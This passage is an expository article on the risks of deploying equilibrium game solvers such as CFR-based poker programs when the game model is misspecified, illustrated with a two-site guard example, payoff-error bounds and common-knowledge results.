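# Risks of deploying equilibrium game solvers when the real game is misspecified

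## What an equilibrium solver computes and what it guarantees

An equilibrium solver is a program that takes the description of a game and works out how to play it. A game here is any situation in which two or more parties choose actions and each party's result depends on what the others choose, such as playing poker, placing guards around a port or bargaining over a contract. Much of the research concerns imperfect-information games, in which players must move without knowing everything that has happened, such as which cards an opponent was dealt. Solvers for these games became famous around the start of 2017, when two of them beat professional poker players. Researchers have since suggested that similar methods might help in financial markets, negotiations and military conflict.

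A solver's output comes with a mathematical guarantee about the *game model*, which is the description of the players, moves, information and payoffs that somebody gives to the solver. The *real game* is the situation in which people use the computed strategy. In poker the two are the same, because the rule book specifies everything that matters. Planning patrols for a port involves no such rule book, so somebody has to estimate what each berth is worth, list the ways an attacker might approach, and decide how much of the patrol an attacker can watch. A *misspecification* is any difference between the game model and the real game that affects what a strategy earns.

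### The parts of a game model

Game theorists usually write such games in "extensive form", as a tree of possible sequences of play. In *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007), Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues describe a game in this form as having a set of players and a set of histories, which are all the sequences of actions that can occur. Each unfinished history has a list of the actions open to whoever moves next, and each finished history has a payoff for each player. Chance, such as the shuffle of a deck, counts as an extra player with fixed, known probabilities.

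The last part makes these games hard. The histories at which a player moves fall into *information sets*, groups of histories that the player cannot tell apart. At the start of a poker hand, the first player sees only her own two cards. All the deals that give her those cards form one information set, and she has to act with the same probabilities in all of them. This format can also represent simultaneous moves. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) explains that rock-paper-scissors can be represented with one player going first, as long as the three resulting positions form a single information set for the second player, who then chooses without knowing the first player's move.

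A strategy gives a probability to each available action at each of a player's information sets. A *mixed strategy* chooses among moves with set probabilities instead of always picking the same one. In theory, chess players never need to mix, but players with hidden information often do. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent who notices that a player always picks rock will win every round.

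### Best response, equilibrium and guaranteed value

The strongest results concern two-player *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain equals the other's loss. If player 1 uses strategy $\sigma_1$ and player 2 uses $\sigma_2$, player 1's average payoff is $u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ and player 2's is $-u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$.

A *best response* is the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent strategy. For player 2, that means the $\sigma_2$ that makes $u$ as small as possible. The *guaranteed value* of $\sigma_1$ is what player 1 still gets when that happens:

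$$g(\sigma_1)=\min_{\sigma_2}u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$$

The *value of the game*, $v$, is the highest guaranteed value that player 1 can reach by choosing well:

$$v=\max_{\sigma_1}g(\sigma_1)$$

A *Nash equilibrium* looks like a different idea. It is a pair of strategies $(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^*)$ from which neither player gains by changing only their own:

$$u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2^*)\le u(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^*)\le u(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2)\quad\text{for all }\sigma_1,\sigma_2$$

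In two-player zero-sum games, a strategy is part of an equilibrium exactly when it maximizes the player's guaranteed payoff. Schmid proves that equilibrium strategies have this property. In an equilibrium, player 2 plays a best response, which in a zero-sum game is also the most damaging reply, so player 1's equilibrium payoff equals the guaranteed value of $\sigma_1^*$. If another strategy guaranteed more, player 1 would gain by switching to it, so the original pair would not be an equilibrium. The other direction relies on von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, by which the highest payoff player 1 can guarantee equals the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold her.

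In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can compute her strategy from any equilibrium and earn at least the game's value $v$ on average, however her opponent plays. In other games this guarantee no longer holds, and an equilibrium strategy can do very badly when the other players follow a different equilibrium.

Real solvers stop a little short of the exact answer. *Exploitability* measures how short:

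$$e(\sigma_1)=v-g(\sigma_1)$$

Exploitability is zero for an equilibrium strategy and positive for anything worse. It is a rather blunt measure. Schmid points out that a strong chess program with one losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns.

### One guard, two sites

A defender has one guard and two sites, worth 10 and 5. An attacker picks one site to attack, without seeing where the guard is. The attack fails if the guard is there. If not, the defender loses the value of the site. The defender's payoffs are:

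| | Attack first site | Attack second site |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard first site** | 0 | −5 |
| **Guard second site** | −10 | 0 |

Always guarding the first site costs 5 against an attacker who knows it, and always guarding the second costs 10. Suppose instead that the defender guards the first site with probability $p$. An attack on the first site then costs $10(1-p)$ on average, and an attack on the second costs $5p$. Raising $p$ lowers one figure and raises the other, so the larger of the two is smallest where they meet:

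$$10(1-p)=5p\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\tfrac{2}{3},\qquad\text{loss}=\tfrac{10}{3}\approx3.33$$

The value of the game to the defender is therefore −3.33. A defender who tossed a fair coin would lose 5 on average to an attacker who attacked the first site, so the coin-toss strategy has an exploitability of 1.67 in this game model.

By the same algebra, the attacker hits the first site with probability 1/3. He attacks the less valuable site twice as often because the guard is usually at the more valuable one.

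With $p=2/3$ the defender loses 3.33 on average, however well or badly the attacker plays. This is the appeal of an equilibrium strategy and also its main drawback. If the attacker always went for the first site, a defender who had noticed the habit would leave the guard there and lose nothing, while the equilibrium defender would still lose 3.33 on average.

### How counterfactual regret minimization works

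Solving a game with two sites takes a line of algebra, but two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has about $3\times10^{14}$ information sets. Most strong poker programs are based on *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), a family of self-play algorithms introduced by Zinkevich and colleagues. The program repeatedly plays both sides of the game and adjusts each side's strategy after every round.

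The adjustment uses *regret*, which is what a player loses by using a strategy instead of the best alternative. CFR keeps a running total of regret for every action at every information set. A round goes like this.

1. Each player's strategy comes from *regret matching*. Actions with positive accumulated regret get probabilities in proportion to it, and the others get zero. If no action has positive regret, all are equally likely.
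2. The program works out what each action would have earned against the opponent's current strategy, and what the current mix earned.
3. It adds the difference to that action's running total.
4. It adds the current strategies to a running average, which is the eventual output.

In symbols, with $R^+(a)$ for the positive part of action $a$'s accumulated regret, step 1 sets

$$\sigma(a)=\frac{R^+(a)}{\sum_{b}R^+(b)}$$

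In the two-site game, the defender and attacker each start by splitting evenly between the sites. Against this attacker, the defender loses 2.5 on average by guarding the first site, 5 by guarding the second, and 3.75 by mixing evenly. The regret is therefore +1.25 for guarding the first site and −1.25 for guarding the second, so the defender guards the first site with certainty in round two. The attacker has also moved entirely to the first site, where it gains nothing, and by round four it attacks only the second. The defender's regret for not guarding the second site grows until, in round seven, the defender guards the first site with probability only 0.2.

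Anyone who stopped the program at that point and used the current strategy would be playing poorly. The average over the seven rounds is 0.81, and the average, not the current strategy, approaches 2/3.

The proof relies on the game being zero-sum. Let $\bar u$ be player 1's average payoff over all the rounds, and let $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ be the two players' average regrets. By the definition of regret, no fixed strategy would have earned player 1 more than $\bar u+\varepsilon_1$ on average against player 2's sequence of strategies. A fixed strategy earns the same average payoff against that sequence as it does against player 2's average strategy, so player 2's average strategy holds player 1 to at most $\bar u+\varepsilon_1$. By the same argument applied to player 2's regret, player 1's average strategy secures at least $\bar u-\varepsilon_2$. The value of the game lies between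 these two numbers, so the payoff that player 1's average strategy guarantees falls short of the value by at most $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$. Both bounds can use the same $\bar u$ only because one player's gain is the other's loss.

For a single information set with $|A|$ actions and a gap of $\Delta$ between the best and worst payoffs, Zinkevich and colleagues proved that regret matching keeps average regret after $T$ rounds below $\Delta\sqrt{|A|}/\sqrt{T}$. Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. After 10,000 rounds of the two-site game, each side's average regret is below 0.15, and the defender's exploitability in the game model is below 0.3.

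Counterfactual weighting makes this workable in a long game. CFR weights the regret at each information set by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead there if the player were trying to reach it. Zinkevich and colleagues showed that a player's overall regret can't exceed the sum of the positive local regrets. The program can therefore treat each information set as a separate small problem instead of listing complete plans for the whole game, whose number grows exponentially.

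Later versions of CFR are much faster. CFR+ resets negative regret totals to zero, updates the players in turn and gives later rounds more weight in the average. In 2015 researchers used it to solve limit Texas hold'em to within a very small error. Schmid says nobody really knows why it so often converges faster than its theoretical bound guarantees. For larger games, *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model* (2025) describes how some researchers train neural networks to approximate CFR's results, while others drop CFR and adjust a network's play directly from self-play. MIT News reported in June 2026 that general-purpose learning algorithms sometimes do better in imperfect-information games than algorithms built on game theory, so that basis may matter less than people assumed.

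### Solving during play

No-limit hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet, has more than $10^{160}$ decision points, so nobody can store a strategy for all of them. A program can instead solve only the rest of the game from the situation that play has reached, as chess programs do.

Hidden information makes it difficult to solve part of a game separately from the rest. A chess program can ignore how a position came about. In poker, the right action depends on which hands the opponent probably holds. Judging that requires knowing how she would have played each hand so far, which depends on what she thinks her opponent holds. A solver that treats the rest of the hand as a new game can produce a strategy that looks optimal but is easy to exploit.

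*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by carrying two sets of numbers from one decision to the next: the probabilities of the program's own possible hands and, for each hand the opponent might hold, a limit on what the opponent could expect to win with it. The program then looks for a strategy for the rest of the hand that keeps the opponent within those limits. If it finds one, the overall strategy is no more exploitable than before. To save time, a neural network estimates the value of positions more than a few actions ahead. Moravčík and colleagues proved that exploitability stays below $k_1\varepsilon+k_2/\sqrt{T}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the network's error, $T$ is the number of CFR rounds at each decision, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game.

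The theorem did not cover the program that actually played and won, even though the rules of poker are fully known. To act at human speed, the program considered only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and betting everything, and Moravčík and colleagues state that this restriction voids the proof.

### The playing record

DeepStack played 33 professional players from 17 countries in November and December 2016. Over 44,852 hands, it won 492 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced opening bets) per hand. Professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. Eleven professionals finished the full 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin.

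In January 2017 a second program, Libratus, built by Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown of Carnegie Mellon University, defeated four specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* reports that Libratus computed a basic strategy in advance with a form of CFR that samples parts of the game tree. Libratus then solved the later stages of each hand during play.

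Poker hides relatively little information, since a Texas hold'em player can hold only 1,326 different hands. Stratego, a board wargame in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces, has more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, so the poker methods require too much computation. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) presented DeepNash, a program that learned the game from scratch but remained weaker than the best humans.

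*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to 1, with four draws. Training cost a few thousand dollars. Ataraxos learns by self-play, without using CFR. A penalty keeps its strategy close to random play at first and then gradually loosens, which stops the two sides from cycling through strategies as the defender and attacker did above. During a game, a second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and a search refines each move. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) have built the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board.

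The Stratego match is better evidence than most because Ataraxos did not adapt to its opponent, and Niemeijer knew this, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned an extra 100 dollars for each win. (The team has put the games online, in *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*.) The match is still weaker evidence than a bound on exploitability, because it shows only that one exceptional player found very little to exploit in 20 games.

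In all these contests, the game model matched the real game. Achieving this took some work in Stratego, where tournament rules forbid a piece to cross the same boundary between squares on more than three consecutive turns and limit how long one piece may chase another. Sokota and colleagues had to write special code for both rules, but because the rules already existed, getting them right was a programming job.

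Sokota and colleagues conclude that practical AI is now within reach for many strategic problems for which people can build "fast, accurate simulators". Public accounts can easily omit that condition. Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, suggests uses in military manoeuvres and business negotiations. An Ars Technica reporter, quoted in MIT News' *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI*, objected that such problems usually lack fixed rules and clear winners. The team replied that work on any real problem starts with a simplified model. That is true, but the solver solves only the simplified model, and somebody still has to establish that the model resembles the real problem.

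### Solver error and misspecification

A computed strategy can do worse than expected because of solver error or because the game model is misspecified. *Solver error* is the distance between the computed strategy and an exact equilibrium of the game model. If a solver for the two-site game stops at $p=0.65$ instead of 2/3, the worst average loss is 3.5 instead of 3.33, so the exploitability in the game model is 0.17. More computing time removes this error but does not correct misspecification. If the second site is actually worth more than 5, further rounds of CFR only bring $p$ closer to 2/3, which is wrong for the real game.

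Published exploitability figures usually measure only solver error. Zinkevich and colleagues ran CFR for two billion rounds on a reduced version of limit hold'em that groups similar hands together. Within that reduced game, the resulting strategy's exploitability was only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, but they warn that an opponent who plays outside it might still exploit the strategy.

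### What the floor rests on

For a fixed strategy $\sigma_1$, the guaranteed value $\min_{\sigma_2}u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ depends only on the player's own payoffs and the strategies open to the opponent, which depend on the moves and on what each side can observe. Mistakes about the opponent's goals or intelligence therefore do not affect this value. The table keeps the defender's probability of guarding the first site at 2/3 and changes one fact about the real game at a time.

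| What the game model has wrong | The real game | Highest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | As modelled | 3.33 |
| Opponent's payoffs | The attacker cares only about the second site | 3.33 |
| Opponent's rationality | The attacker picks a site at random | 3.33 |
| Own payoffs | The second site is worth 8 to the defender | 5.33 |
| Chance | The guard stops only 80% of attacks on the guarded site | 4.67 |
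| Available moves | The attacker can hit both sites at once | 6.67 |
| Information | The attacker sees where the guard is before choosing | 6.67 |

In the second and third rows, the floor survives a wrong guess about the attacker's motives, but the strategy may no longer be the best one available. If the attacker wants only the second site, a defender who knew this would guard that site and lose nothing. The floor also holds only if the numbers in the model are the defender's own. A planner who fills in the model with the attacker's presumed gains and then solves it as a zero-sum game has made the mistake in the fourth row.

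The last row needs some care because the defender can publish the figure of 2/3 without loss but must keep the guard's location each day secret. The guarantee already allows for an opponent who knows the strategy. If the day's location leaks, however, randomizing does harm, because the mixed strategy loses 6.67. The solution to a correct model of the leaky situation is to guard the first site every day and lose 5.

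The table leaves out some conditions. The guard must follow the computed probabilities without falling into a predictable pattern. The guard must also face only one opponent, or the model must treat all the other players as a single hostile team, which is safe but can be very pessimistic. CFR's proof also assumes players remember their own past moves and observations.

The 3.33 is an average, and on any single day the defender loses 0, 5 or 10. Over a thousand days the difference hardly matters. But a defender who has only one day, and for whom losing the first site would be more than twice as bad as losing the second, should not have used 10 and 5 as the losses.

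## Wrong payoffs: how errors in the numbers reach the strategy

Estimated payoffs are rarely exactly right. If the errors are small, an equilibrium strategy is usually still nearly as good as the best one available, and there is a short proof of this. The proof does not guarantee that the strategy will do as well as the solver forecasts, and outside zero-sum games it assumes that all the players work from the same game model.

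### A limit on the damage

Suppose every payoff in the game model is within $\tau$ of the corresponding payoff in the real game. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) proved in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* that any Nash equilibrium of the model is then a *2τ-equilibrium* of the real game. In a 2τ-equilibrium, no player can gain more than $2\tau$ by changing only their own strategy.

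To see why, take one player, hold everybody else's strategies fixed, and compare staying with the equilibrium strategy to switching to some other strategy. Write $\hat r$ for her payoff in the game model and $r$ for her payoff in the real game. Then

$$r(\text{switch})\le\hat r(\text{switch})+\tau\le\hat r(\text{stay})+\tau\le r(\text{stay})+2\tau$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the errors. The middle step holds because the strategies are an equilibrium of the game model, so no player gains by switching in that model. The argument also covers mixed strategies, because an average of payoffs that are each off by at most $\tau$ is itself off by at most $\tau$. It holds for any number of players, whether or not the game is zero-sum.

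The factor of two is needed. Suppose a player has two options that are really worth 10 and 4. If the model understates the better option by 3 and overstates the worse one by 3, it lists both at 7. The solver may then pick the worse one, which gives the player 6 less, twice the error in either payoff.

In a two-player zero-sum game, similar reasoning gives a floor that holds whatever the opponent does. Let $\hat v$ be the value of the game model, $v$ the value of the real game, and $g$ the guaranteed value of a strategy in the real game. The computed strategy $\hat\sigma$ guarantees $\hat v$ in the model. Moving every payoff by at most $\tau$ moves the worst case by at most $\tau$, so

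$$g(\hat\sigma)\ge\hat v-\tau$$

The best strategy for the real game would also guarantee at least $v-\tau$ in the model, so $\hat v\ge v-\tau$. Putting the two together,

$$g(\hat\sigma)\ge v-2\tau$$

If the strategy has an exploitability of $e$ in the game model, this solver error lowers the floor further, to $v-2\tau-e$. These bounds assume that only the payoffs are wrong, because a move missing from the model has no payoff there to compare with the real one.

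The bound is useful only to someone who knows $\tau$. Tuyls and colleagues could estimate it because they had records of play. They treated whole playing programs as strategies and calculated each payoff from past matches. In one case they compared three versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, using between 63 and 133 matches for each pair. They had 78% confidence that the equilibrium they found was a $2\tau$-equilibrium with $\tau=0.15$, where a certain win counts as 1, so a player might still raise its win rate by up to 30 percentage points by switching strategies.

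The paper also examines Leduc poker, a toy game with six cards, using three strategies for each side. Playing 100 games for each combination of strategies gave practically no confidence that the payoffs were accurate to within 0.05 chips. Reaching 95% confidence would have required 886,000 games per combination.

A port's defenders can't stage 886,000 attacks to estimate $\tau$. In most proposed applications of solvers, experts have to set $\tau$ by guessing how wrong their own guesses are.

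### When the second site is really worth 8

In the two-site game, the solver's strategy was to guard the first site with probability 2/3, which would keep the defender's average loss to at most 3.33 if the model's payoffs were correct. Suppose the second site, valued at 5 in the model, is really worth 8.

An attack on the second site then costs the defender $8\times\tfrac23=5.33$ on average. With the right number she would have solved

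$$10(1-p)=8p\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\tfrac{5}{9},\qquad\text{loss}=\tfrac{40}{9}\approx4.44$$

Her regret for having used the wrong number is therefore $5.33-4.44=0.89$, which is also the strategy's exploitability in the real game. The largest payoff error is 3, so the upper bound on her regret is 6.

The error in the solver's forecast is much larger than the loss caused by its strategy. The defender can lose 2.00 more than the forecast loss of 3.33. Of this, 1.11 arises because the real game is worse for her than she thought, and no placement of the guard could have avoided it. The other 0.89 comes from guarding the wrong site too often.

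An error in the payoffs can make the forecast wrong without changing the optimal strategy. If both sites were really worth twice as much, the defender would lose 6.67 instead of 3.33, but guarding the first site with probability 2/3 would still be optimal. The strategy stays the same because it depends only on the payoffs' relative sizes. The forecast error matters when someone uses the forecast itself, for example to decide that one guard is enough.

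The direction of the error matters too. The table keeps the defender at 2/3 and varies the real value of the second site.

| Real value of second site | Highest average loss at 2/3 | Lowest achievable | Regret | Bound ($2\tau$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 5.33 | 4.44 | 0.89 | 6 |
| 20 | 13.33 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 30 |

A defender who overestimates her losses keeps the 3.33 guarantee but wastes effort on a site that hardly matters. If she underestimates them, she also loses the guarantee.

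### Which errors count

The 2τ bound is often very loose because it depends on the single worst error, wherever in the game that error lies. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, proved a sharper one in September 2026. They weight each error by how often the opponent's equilibrium strategy in the game model leads to it. Let $\hat q_j$ be the probability that this strategy gives to the opponent's option $j$, and let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the model's payoff minus the real payoff when the player uses option $i$ against it. The player's regret is then at most

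$$2\max_i\sum_j\hat q_j\,|\Delta_{ij}|$$

The sum weights errors in the payoffs for option $j$ by how often the opponent uses $j$, so if the opponent never uses it, those errors add nothing, however large they are.

In the two-site game, the model's attacker hits the second site with probability 2/3. Only one entry is wrong, by 3, so the weighted error is 2 and the bound falls from 6 to 4. Lanier and colleagues tighten it further by keeping track of signs. An error harms a player only if it makes the chosen strategy look better than it is or makes an alternative look worse. Counting only harmful errors brings the bound down to 1.33. This is exactly what the defender loses here by not switching, if the attacker keeps to the model's strategy. She loses 4.67 on average and could have lost 3.33 by always guarding the second site. (The 0.89 above is a different quantity, because it compares worst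 cases over all attackers.)

Lanier and colleagues wanted the bound for games whose payoffs come from a simulator. Each payoff takes many simulator runs, so their program simulates a few pairs of strategies and predicts the payoffs for the rest with a neural network. They tested the bounds on three artificial games with 21 strategies per side (441 pairs). Over 240 test runs, the signed bound averaged a quarter of the standard one. It overestimated the actual exploitability by a median factor of 2.3, compared with 11.4 for the standard bound. With the solver error added, both bounds held in every run.

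The number of payoffs that matter varies greatly between games. When the equilibrium used only two strategies per player, the payoffs for 80 of the 441 strategy pairs determined both players' regrets. In a game of dividing soldiers between battlefields, the equilibrium used twelve strategies per player and the number rose to 360. A planner could use the same count to decide which estimates to recheck.

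Lanier and colleagues note that the inequality holds for payoff errors of any origin, but they studied only errors in estimating what the simulator would return. If the simulator misrepresents the network, their program will estimate the wrong payoffs. The signed bound requires the true payoffs, so it is suited to analysis after the fact. Their alternative, which an analyst can compute in advance, assumes the best possible payoff wherever nobody has run the simulator and treats the simulator's payoffs as correct everywhere else.

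A defender who reads only her own half of the result can miss a serious error. Suppose the example has a third site, worth 1 in the model but 20 in reality. In the model's equilibrium the attacker ignores this site and the defender never guards it, so the error adds nothing to the defender's half of the bound. But a real attacker will attack it, and the defender will lose 20 every time when she could have held the loss to 6.67. The error does appear in the attacker's half, as a very large regret for not attacking the third site. The defender therefore needs the full bound, which takes the larger of the two halves.

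### When the players use different models

The floor of $v-2\tau$ does not apply outside two-player zero-sum games. There, a 2τ-equilibrium guarantees only that each player could gain at most 2τ by switching while the others play their parts of the same equilibrium. The others may play something else, and the equilibrium itself may be a poor one.

*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) points out that small payoff errors put no limit on how far the payoffs in the model's worst equilibrium can be from those in the real game's worst equilibrium. Suppose that two partners each choose a new standard or an old one, and earn 100 each if both choose the new one and nothing otherwise. Both choosing the old standard is an equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone. But if a partner who switches alone to the new standard earns 0.01, that equilibrium disappears, and the only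 one left gives each partner 100. An error of 0.01 therefore changes the worst equilibrium payoff from 0 to 100.

Pahl and Pimienta (2025), in *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, worked out which equilibria survive small payoff changes in two-player games. In one example, a firm can stay out of a market and earn 2, or enter and earn 3 if the rival accommodates it. The firm enters in one equilibrium and stays out in another because it expects the rival not to accommodate it. The equilibrium where it stays out survives small payoff changes in the original game, but not once the analyst lists some of the players' mixed strategies as separate options, even though this changes nothing of substance. The equilibrium where it enters survives in both versions. A solver that returns a single equilibrium does not show which kind it has found.

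A player who knows their own payoffs exactly can still do worse by misjudging the opponent's. Zwillinger and San Clemente (2023), in *Game theory analysis when playing the wrong game*, examined all 78 two-by-two games in which each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties. They let player 1 make one mistake about player 2, such as swapping second and third preferences. The mistake never mattered in 22 games, but in 44 player 1 did worse on average under every assumption they tried about what each side knew. The loss could be as large as 3, from the best outcome to the worst, although no payoff was wrong by more than 1. Allowing for a range of possible payoffs cut the largest loss to 2. They also report an average loss of 54% when player 1 is certain of the wrong ranking, but this figure deserves less weight because the payoffs record only an order of preference.

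The first example is the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979 to 1981, using preference rankings that the political scientist Steven Brams assigned to President Carter and Ayatollah Khomeini. If both men choose at once, Carter's mistaken ranking of Khomeini's preferences leads to the same equilibrium as the correct one, because one of Carter's options is better for him whatever Khomeini does. The mistake matters if Carter commits first to his other option. He would expect Khomeini to give way and the United States to get its second-best outcome, but given Khomeini's actual preferences, Khomeini would not give way and the United States would get its worst outcome.

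In *Game-to-Real Gap* (January 2026), Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues define this gap as the difference between the result a player's own game model predicts and the result the player gets. They studied network games, in which each player chooses how much effort to make and the reward for that effort depends on how much the others make. They proved that the gap can be arbitrarily large even if the players' models are arbitrarily similar.

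Their proofs use three players, but two are enough to show how it works. Let two firms choose investments $u_1$ and $u_2$, and let firm 1's profit be

$$u_1(1+c\,u_2)-\tfrac12u_1^2$$

Firm 2's profit has the same form. The number $c$ measures how much one firm's investment raises the return on the other's. Firm 1 does best by investing $1+c\,u_2$. If both firms have the same $c$, each invests $1/(1-c)$ in equilibrium.

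Firm 1 has $c=0.99$ and assumes the same of firm 2. It invests 100, expects firm 2 to invest 100, and forecasts a profit of 5,000. Firm 2 in fact has $c=0.98$ and assumes the same of firm 1, so it invests 50. Firm 1's profit comes out at

$$100\,(1+0.99\times50)-\tfrac12\times100^2=50$$

Each firm was exactly right about itself and wrong by only 0.01 about the other, yet firm 1 received a hundredth of what it expected. Firm 2 expected 1,250 and got 3,700. Making the two models more alike does not necessarily help. With $c=0.999$ and $c=0.998$, the disagreement is a tenth as large, but firm 1 expects 500,000 and gets 500.

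These numbers are so bad because $c$ is close to 1. Each firm's investment justifies more investment by the other, which justifies more by the first, so a slight difference in $c$ compounds over the whole loop. In their general analysis, Ferguson and colleagues traced a network's vulnerability to this near-runaway feedback. In their simulations of random networks with weaker feedback, the gaps widened as the players' models moved apart, but they stayed finite, and some players did better than they had expected. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it is not evidence that a typical market or power grid behaves like these two firms.

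This is consistent with the 2τ bound, where τ is the largest error in any payoff. An error of 0.01 in $c$ changes a payoff by $0.01\,u_1u_2$, which can be arbitrarily large when investment is unlimited. τ is therefore infinite, and the bound guarantees nothing.

Capping investment at 100 makes $\tau$ equal to 100 and the bound 200. Firm 1's forecast is still wrong by 4,950. Against a rival that invests 50, firm 1 could have earned 1,275 by investing 50.5, so its regret is 1,225, also far above 200. The bound still holds because it applies when both firms take their strategies from the same model, which they did not do here. Had both invested 100, as firm 1's model prescribes, neither could have gained more than 0.5 by investing a different amount.

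### What each side knows about the other's knowledge

A game model usually also makes the easily missed assumption that its payoffs are *common knowledge*, meaning that everybody knows them, everybody knows that everybody knows them, and so on without end. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that a lack of common knowledge can matter even when many of these levels hold.

Weinstein and Yildiz give a numerical version in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*. Two allies each decide whether to attack. In good conditions, an ally gains 0.4 if both attack and loses 0.6 if it attacks alone. An ally that stays home always gets 0. If it were common knowledge that conditions are good, both attacking and both staying home would be equilibria.

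In a variant of this game, conditions are bad half the time, and attacking in bad conditions loses money whatever the other ally does. Only ally 1 sees the conditions. If they are good, ally 1's computer sends a message to ally 2's computer, which confirms it, and the computers keep confirming each other's confirmations until a message is lost. Each message, including the first, has a 50% chance of being lost.

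If ally 2 has received no message, it thinks conditions are bad with probability 2/3 and stays home. If ally 1 knows that conditions are good but has had no reply, it thinks with probability 2/3 that its first message never arrived, in which case ally 2 stays home. Attacking would earn ally 1 at most $\tfrac13\times0.4-\tfrac23\times0.6=-0.27$, so it stays home too. If ally 2 has received one message but no answer to its confirmation, it faces the same odds and also stays home, and the same reasoning applies to each further message. Neither ally attacks even after fifty messages, when both know that conditions are good and each knows that the other knows, through many levels.

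The result reverses if the other possibility is *excellent* conditions, in which attacking is worthwhile whatever the other ally does. By the same reasoning, both allies then always attack. After fifty messages, the allies in the two cases have almost the same beliefs about the conditions and about each other, yet they attack in one case and not in the other.

An action is *rationalizable* if a player can defend it with some belief about the others that credits them with defensible actions too. Weinstein and Yildiz proved in 2007 that any rationalizable action in a finite game model is the only rationalizable one in some other model that nearly matches the original. The two models can nearly match up to any chosen number of levels of "she thinks that I think". So when a game has several equilibria and a solver settles on one, a difference in beliefs too remote for anyone to check could have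 made any of the others the right answer. If the original model has only one rationalizable action, small differences in beliefs do not matter.

How worrying this is depends on what we let the players believe. The theorem needs a "richness" condition: for every action, there must be some conceivable situation in which it is the best choice no matter what the others do. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, points out that this means assuming no common knowledge about payoffs, and he considers the condition needlessly demanding in many settings. For example, two firms negotiating a contract may be unsure of each other's costs, but both know that neither wants to pay more for the same goods.

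The theorem also uses a loose standard for which models count as close. In the allies example, the supposedly negligible alternative had a prior probability of one half. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that under a stricter standard, which also requires similar prior probabilities, a nearby model can still lead both allies to stay home, but none can lead both to attack. They defend their own standard for situations with no commonly known starting point, which probably describes most crises. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024) identifies how close two models have to be for their approximate equilibrium outcomes to be close too. The test is approximate common knowledge, in which everybody thinks something very likely, thinks it very likely that everybody else does, and so on at every level, not just the first fifty.

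Zero-sum games do not have this problem. *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault, 2021) shows that approximate knowledge is as good as common knowledge in these games, so remote beliefs about beliefs cannot make the value of the game jump suddenly. The problem arises in the allies' game because the allies need to coordinate, whereas opponents in poker have nothing to coordinate on.

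A similar difficulty arises in games that unfold over several moves, even without the richness condition. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2021), in *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments*, let players disagree slightly about which payoffs are possible. Predictions based on reading a surprising move as a deliberate sign of private information then become unreliable, but those based on reading it as a mistake remain stable.

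Stable predictions are not necessarily good advice, as the Battle of Myeongnyang illustrates. In 1597 the Korean admiral Yi Sun-sin met more than 120 Japanese warships with 13 vessels in the Myeongnyang Strait. The Japanese commanders did not consider what a skilled opponent might know that made such a fight worth accepting. They attacked with the current behind them, but it reversed and they lost 30 ships.

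## Missing moves and lost detail

The bounds on payoff errors cover only the moves in the game model. Suppose the defender in the two-site example has a third site, worth 6, which the planner left out. The solver still puts the guard at the first site with probability 2/3 and at the second with probability 1/3, and forecasts an average loss of at most 3.33. The guard never visits the third site, so the defender loses 6 every time an attacker strikes there.

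Every number in the original table is correct. The largest payoff error $\tau$ is therefore zero, and the $2\tau$ bound puts the defender's regret at zero as well. With the third site in the model, she would have solved

$$10(1-p_1)=5(1-p_2)=6(1-p_3),\qquad p_1+p_2+p_3=1$$

This gives probabilities of 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7 for the three sites and an average loss of $30/7\approx4.29$, so her actual regret is 1.71. She would have lost 60 if the missing site had been worth 60, but nothing extra if it had been worth less than 3.33, because the attacker could do better at the sites she knew about.

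Poker is the clearest setting for studying this kind of error because its rules define every legal move. Researchers can deliberately leave some moves out and measure how much worse the resulting strategy performs in the complete game.

### How poker programs shrink the game

No-limit hold'em is far too large to solve directly, so for years the best programs solved an *abstraction*, a smaller game that stands in for the full one. Programmers shrink the game by merging situations and dropping moves.

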